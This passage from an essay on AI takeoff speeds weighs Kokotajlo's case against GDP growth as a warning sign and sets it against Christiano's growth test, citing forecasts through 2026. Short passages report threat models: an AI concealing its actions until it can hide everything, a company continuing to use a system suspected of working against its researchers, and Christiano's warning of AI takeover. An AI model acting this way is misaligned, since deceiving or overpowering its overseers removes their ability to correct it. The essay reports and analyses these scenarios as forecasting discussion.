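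Trammell (2026) gives a simple example in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*. Growth in real consumption is the average growth of all goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. At first an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose supply grows by 1% a year. As food becomes more plentiful, extra food is less valuable to people, so they spend a growing share of their money on music. Once music is 80% of spending, growth is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1% = 1.8%, and it eventually falls towards 1%. People have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well, but measured growth has fallen.

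Trammell accepted that GDP works well for comparing countries, or one country at different times. He argued that it is much worse for comparing possible futures, and that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. His examples show that this is possible but don't establish how likely it is. If he is right, Cotra's definition of transformative AI is also flawed, because it relies on growth to measure how much AI has changed the world, even though it leaves out the deployment lag.

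### What forecasters measure now

Most of the recent takeoff models measure the time between levels of AI capability. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Kokotajlo and three colleagues measured takeoff from the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff, to artificial superintelligence (ASI). They defined ASI as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), takeoff starts later, with an AI that surpasses human AI researchers. The same events would therefore count as a shorter takeoff by METR's definition.

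These measures avoid both objections to GDP, but their starting points are hard to observe. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) based its forecast of the Automated Coder mostly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. In a simplified version, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, expected uplift minus one to double every five months, and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. But estimates of current uplift ranged from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound, to 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff. With the same doubling time, the forecast would be about 44 months from the low estimate and 13 months from the high one.

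Economic measures have also returned, with AI revenue in place of GDP. In December 2025, Kokotajlo called the date when AI revenue would make up most of the world economy a "decent proxy" for the arrival of AGI, though he trusted it less than his model. Frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and at 4.1-fold annual growth they would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. His colleague Thomas Larsen suggested in *Here's an argument for short timelines that I take seriously* that the leading company would be earning between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrived. Revenue is public and grows long before world output does, but nobody knows what level corresponds to AGI, and AI that a government keeps for itself generates no revenue.

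Kokotajlo's project tracks something close to two of his five conditions when it compares events with its *AI 2027* scenario, though it doesn't use the five to measure takeoff speed. On multipolarity, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead cited an index that put the best Chinese models about four months behind the best American ones. They had chosen a survey to measure public awareness of AI, and their forecast of its result was their largest error. The survey showed no increase, although AI seemed much more salient to them than it had a year before, and they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure.

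## Did the argument change the takeoff debate?

LessWrong users vote each year on which older posts made a significant intellectual contribution. For the review of posts from 2020, they nominated 400 posts and reviewed 121, including Kokotajlo's essay. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review*, 211 users took part in the final vote. The essay turned one reader against GDP as a metric, and that reader gave Kokotajlo a share of the money they donated to thank authors. In 2023 LessWrong's editors included the essay in *The Carving of Reality*, a printed collection of 43 essays. Their announcement, *Book Launch*, lists seven essays on timelines and takeoff, three of them by Kokotajlo.

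Cotra's draft report on AI timelines was the clear favourite among Alignment Forum voters, and it uses the growth-based definition of transformative AI that Kokotajlo had criticised. But Kokotajlo also thought Cotra's model was the best starting point for forecasting timelines, so the vote doesn't mean that voters rejected his argument.

In a review of the essay, Kokotajlo stood by it and went further, arguing against any use of Christiano's test or of Cotra's definition, for which the essay had some praise. Kokotajlo also wrote that most AI risk comes from scenarios in which the point of no return arrives before growth accelerates.

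Someone could accept that last claim and still expect growth to accelerate first. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it does, and that the warning this gives keeps the chance of catastrophe down to 10%. In the other 30% of cases there is no warning, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. The total risk is 7% + 12% = 19%, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the less likely case. A person trying to reduce the risk might sensibly prepare for a future without an economic warning, even if they think it unlikely.

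Kokotajlo also asked for more objections. He wrote that lots of people shared Christiano's view, so plenty of them should be able to argue for it. The only objections he mentioned came from Christiano.

### Christiano's case for growth coming first

Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. According to Kokotajlo's account of their conversation, Christiano argued that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies could therefore deploy a new system and speed up the economy with it in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one.

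This argument counters the scenarios in which growth lags because useful technology spreads slowly. A factory that replaced steam power with electric motors had to reorganise its machinery, but a company can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out, often through software its staff already have. If adoption takes only months, a dangerous system has to follow very soon after a useful one to arrive before the growth figures rise. The argument is weaker if better systems also arrive more quickly, because a six-month adoption period gives little warning if developers build a much better system every three months.

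AI revenue gave the slow-takeoff side another argument. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, one supporter imagined a believer in fast takeoff who thinks AI's yearly revenue before explosive growth could peak anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with equal probability for each of the six tenfold steps. This believer would give revenue a two-thirds chance of passing the first two steps and reaching $1 billion, so if it does, the odds should shift towards a slow takeoff by a factor of 1.5. The factor is about 2.2 at $20 billion, roughly what frontier AI companies were earning in late 2025, and 3 at $100 billion.

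A critic replied that fast takeoff doesn't imply any particular forecast of revenue from weaker AI, just as conservation of energy doesn't imply a particular half-life for tritium. That is a reasonable defence for people who think today's kind of AI could become as important as the internet and then level off. But the slow-takeoff view would have been wrong if revenue had stopped growing, so it deserves some credit because revenue kept growing.

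### How fast would AI output have to grow?

The tripling example in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* also supports Christiano, though only narrowly. It assumes that AI output simply adds to human output. If human output grows by 3% a year, the verdict on Christiano's test depends on the growth rate of AI output:

| Yearly growth in AI output | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins (human output = 1) | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
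|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.9 | 3.1-fold | Slow |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 1.7-fold | Fast |
| 10-fold | 0.1 | 1.3-fold | Fast |

The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is about 3.2-fold annual growth in AI output. In December 2025, Kokotajlo extrapolated AI companies' revenue using 4.1-fold annual growth. If AI output kept growing at that rate until it rivalled human output, the takeoff would be fast.

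Real economies differ from this example in ways that could change the verdict. One reply to the post discussed several of them. It was probably by Christiano, since the writer referred to the growth test as something he had said and to the 30% chance he had once given a fast takeoff. The most important difference is that people and AI may do better together than apart. If AI can handle tasks that take an hour but not projects that take a month, people can manage the projects and leave the short tasks to AI, so together they produce more than they would separately. AI would then raise growth earlier, and the takeoff would be slower. The writer thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that this effect alone would make the takeoff clearly slow. A shortage of computers and other capital would also slow the takeoff.

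He also gave a reason to expect a faster takeoff. Only a small minority of people work on AI research, but a large share of AI systems might. AI progress could then start to accelerate when AI does as much work as millions of people, long before it does as much as the billions in the world's workforce. Taking all this into account, he raised his chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. Almost all of that was for cases close to the dividing line between fast and slow.

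The example also assumes that deployment keeps up with capability, because "AI output" means what people actually produce with AI. If regulation held output down until AI could get around the regulators, as Yudkowsky expected, output might then jump, and the takeoff would be fast.

### Short timelines or a slow takeoff

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speeds in 2021, one of their main disagreements was whether a slightly worse AI would have only a slightly smaller impact. Yudkowsky thought the impact could be far smaller. He argued that chimpanzees have most of the biology behind human intelligence but nowhere near 10% of humans' effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution hadn't optimized chimpanzees to be useful, whereas developers will try to make every generation of AI useful. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI able to hide only 95% of what it was doing would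 do nothing suspicious, because it might get caught, while one able to hide everything would act. A small improvement in capability would then make a huge difference, with no smaller incident beforehand to alarm people.

In the comments, Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, listed what a four-year doubling would require. Developers would have to build AI that could double world output, then take at least four more years to reach superintelligence. Businesses would have to use the weaker AI across the economy, and regulators would have to let them. Five independent conditions with an 80% chance each would all hold only 33% of the time. But these conditions are not independent, because companies would have a strong reason to deploy AI that could make trillions of dollars, and governments would have a reason to allow it.

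Kokotajlo thought the main difficulty was reconciling short timelines with a slow takeoff. He wrote that if AGI arrived in 2030, then on Christiano's view world output should double in 2029, after already doubling between 2025 and 2028. Growth should probably have been picking up by the time of the debate, but he saw no sign of that. A forecaster therefore had to give up either short timelines or a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo thought Christiano and Cotra mostly gave up short timelines. He mostly gave up a slow takeoff, because he found the arguments for short timelines more solid.

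Christiano agreed that if AGI came within ten years, there would be no time for big, broad effects on the economy first. In that case he expected takeoff to take about a year, and very likely more than two months. But he didn't think the arguments for short timelines justified a 20% chance of AGI within ten years.

Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance on his own test, and Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reported about one in three. Kokotajlo had missed or forgotten this, and said he disagreed with Christiano much less than he had thought. He put his own chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense of the term and 85% on Christiano's test, so the choice of definition changed his estimate by roughly 15 points.

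In December 2024, after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, a Twitter user wrote that the world was in the early stages of a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. A LessWrong commenter disagreed, using the same reasoning as Kokotajlo. The commenter argued that superintelligence would double output in a year or less, so the takeoff would be slow only if weaker systems were in wide use long enough to double output first. If superintelligence was only a few years away, little time was left for that to happen.

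### Stronger AI with ordinary growth

The world economy grew by about 3% in 2025, much as it had in earlier years. This partly tests an inference Kokotajlo had opposed, that if TAI was coming by 2032, growth would reach 8% by 2025. Suppose a forecaster gave TAI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, and thought 8% growth by 2025 had a 90% chance if TAI was coming by 2032 and no chance otherwise. When 2025 ended without that growth, the forecaster should have lowered the chance of TAI by 2032 to about 9%.

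AI progress since then makes such a large drop look like a mistake. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the AI company Anthropic and estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and reported that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The old inference would be refuted outright only if TAI arrived by 2032, but a year of 3% growth was clearly poor evidence that AI progress would be slow.

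METR's finding also fits the reason given in reply to the tripling example for expecting a faster takeoff, which was that AI would speed up AI research before it did much for the rest of the economy. In November 2026, Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, asked Christiano why AI revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

Some economists expect very capable AI but only modest growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) wrote that an explosion in AI capabilities was already happening, but that growth above 10% in advanced economies was extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI could push growth to 10–15%, but thought 4–5% was a more reasonable baseline, and called even that massive. At 4.5% a year, output takes about 16 years to double. If Moll and Imas are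 right, Christiano's four-year doubling won't happen in advanced economies by the late 2030s, however capable AI becomes. That supports Kokotajlo's claim that growth can lag far behind capability, but not his further claim that control would be lost in the meantime, which is a question about politics and AI safety more than economics.

The choice Kokotajlo described in 2021 has also become starker. If the world economy grows by 3% again in 2026, it would need to grow by about 37% in each of 2027 and 2028 to double over the four years 2025–2028. Anyone who now expects AGI by 2030 can therefore hardly expect a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, unless AGI takes years to affect output.

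In the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, explosive growth comes too late to be a warning. In the darker of its two endings, the leading AI company decides in late 2027 to keep using a system that its researchers suspect of working against them, and the economic boom follows in 2028. People who already accepted the argument wrote the scenario, so it illustrates this order of events but isn't evidence for it.

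Other forecasters kept using GDP growth as a milestone. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett compared their forecasts for sustained GDP growth above 5%, although Barnett had pointed out the lag in his comment on Kokotajlo's essay. A growth milestone still makes sense for someone who wants to know when AI will transform the economy.

Erdil debated Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast in November 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) wrote that they mainly disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. His earlier interview with Patel had opened with the idea that AGI would take another three decades. Patel had expected a debate but found they agreed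 on a lot. Both thought even the lower probability was high enough for society to need a serious plan, and neither needed a jump in GDP to reach that conclusion.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board, began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quoted his explanation that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In an interview that month with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*, he gave superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if development didn't slow down. He put the risk of a takeover over the same period at closer to 10% than 1%.

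These forecasts are far more urgent than the ones Christiano made in 2021, but they aren't a concession to Kokotajlo. Christiano had always thought a fast takeoff was quite possible, and had said that AGI within ten years would mean a faster takeoff. The disagreement over GDP was about whether growth would accelerate before a takeover, and a shorter timeline doesn't settle that. Someone who thinks a takeover could happen within three years might also expect growth to rise sharply in the second, which would leave little time to react.

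Ordinary growth in 2026 shows that AI can improve very quickly without much effect on total output, which is the part of Kokotajlo's argument that critics could most easily have doubted in 2020. It does not show that people have already passed the point of no return, because growth would also be ordinary if AI were much less dangerous than he feared, or if firms were slow to adopt it. Whether people can still prevent a catastrophe depends on things like whether developers can keep control of their systems and whether governments could make them stop. Christiano told Patel that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which only makes sense as advice if he thinks they still have time to act on it.
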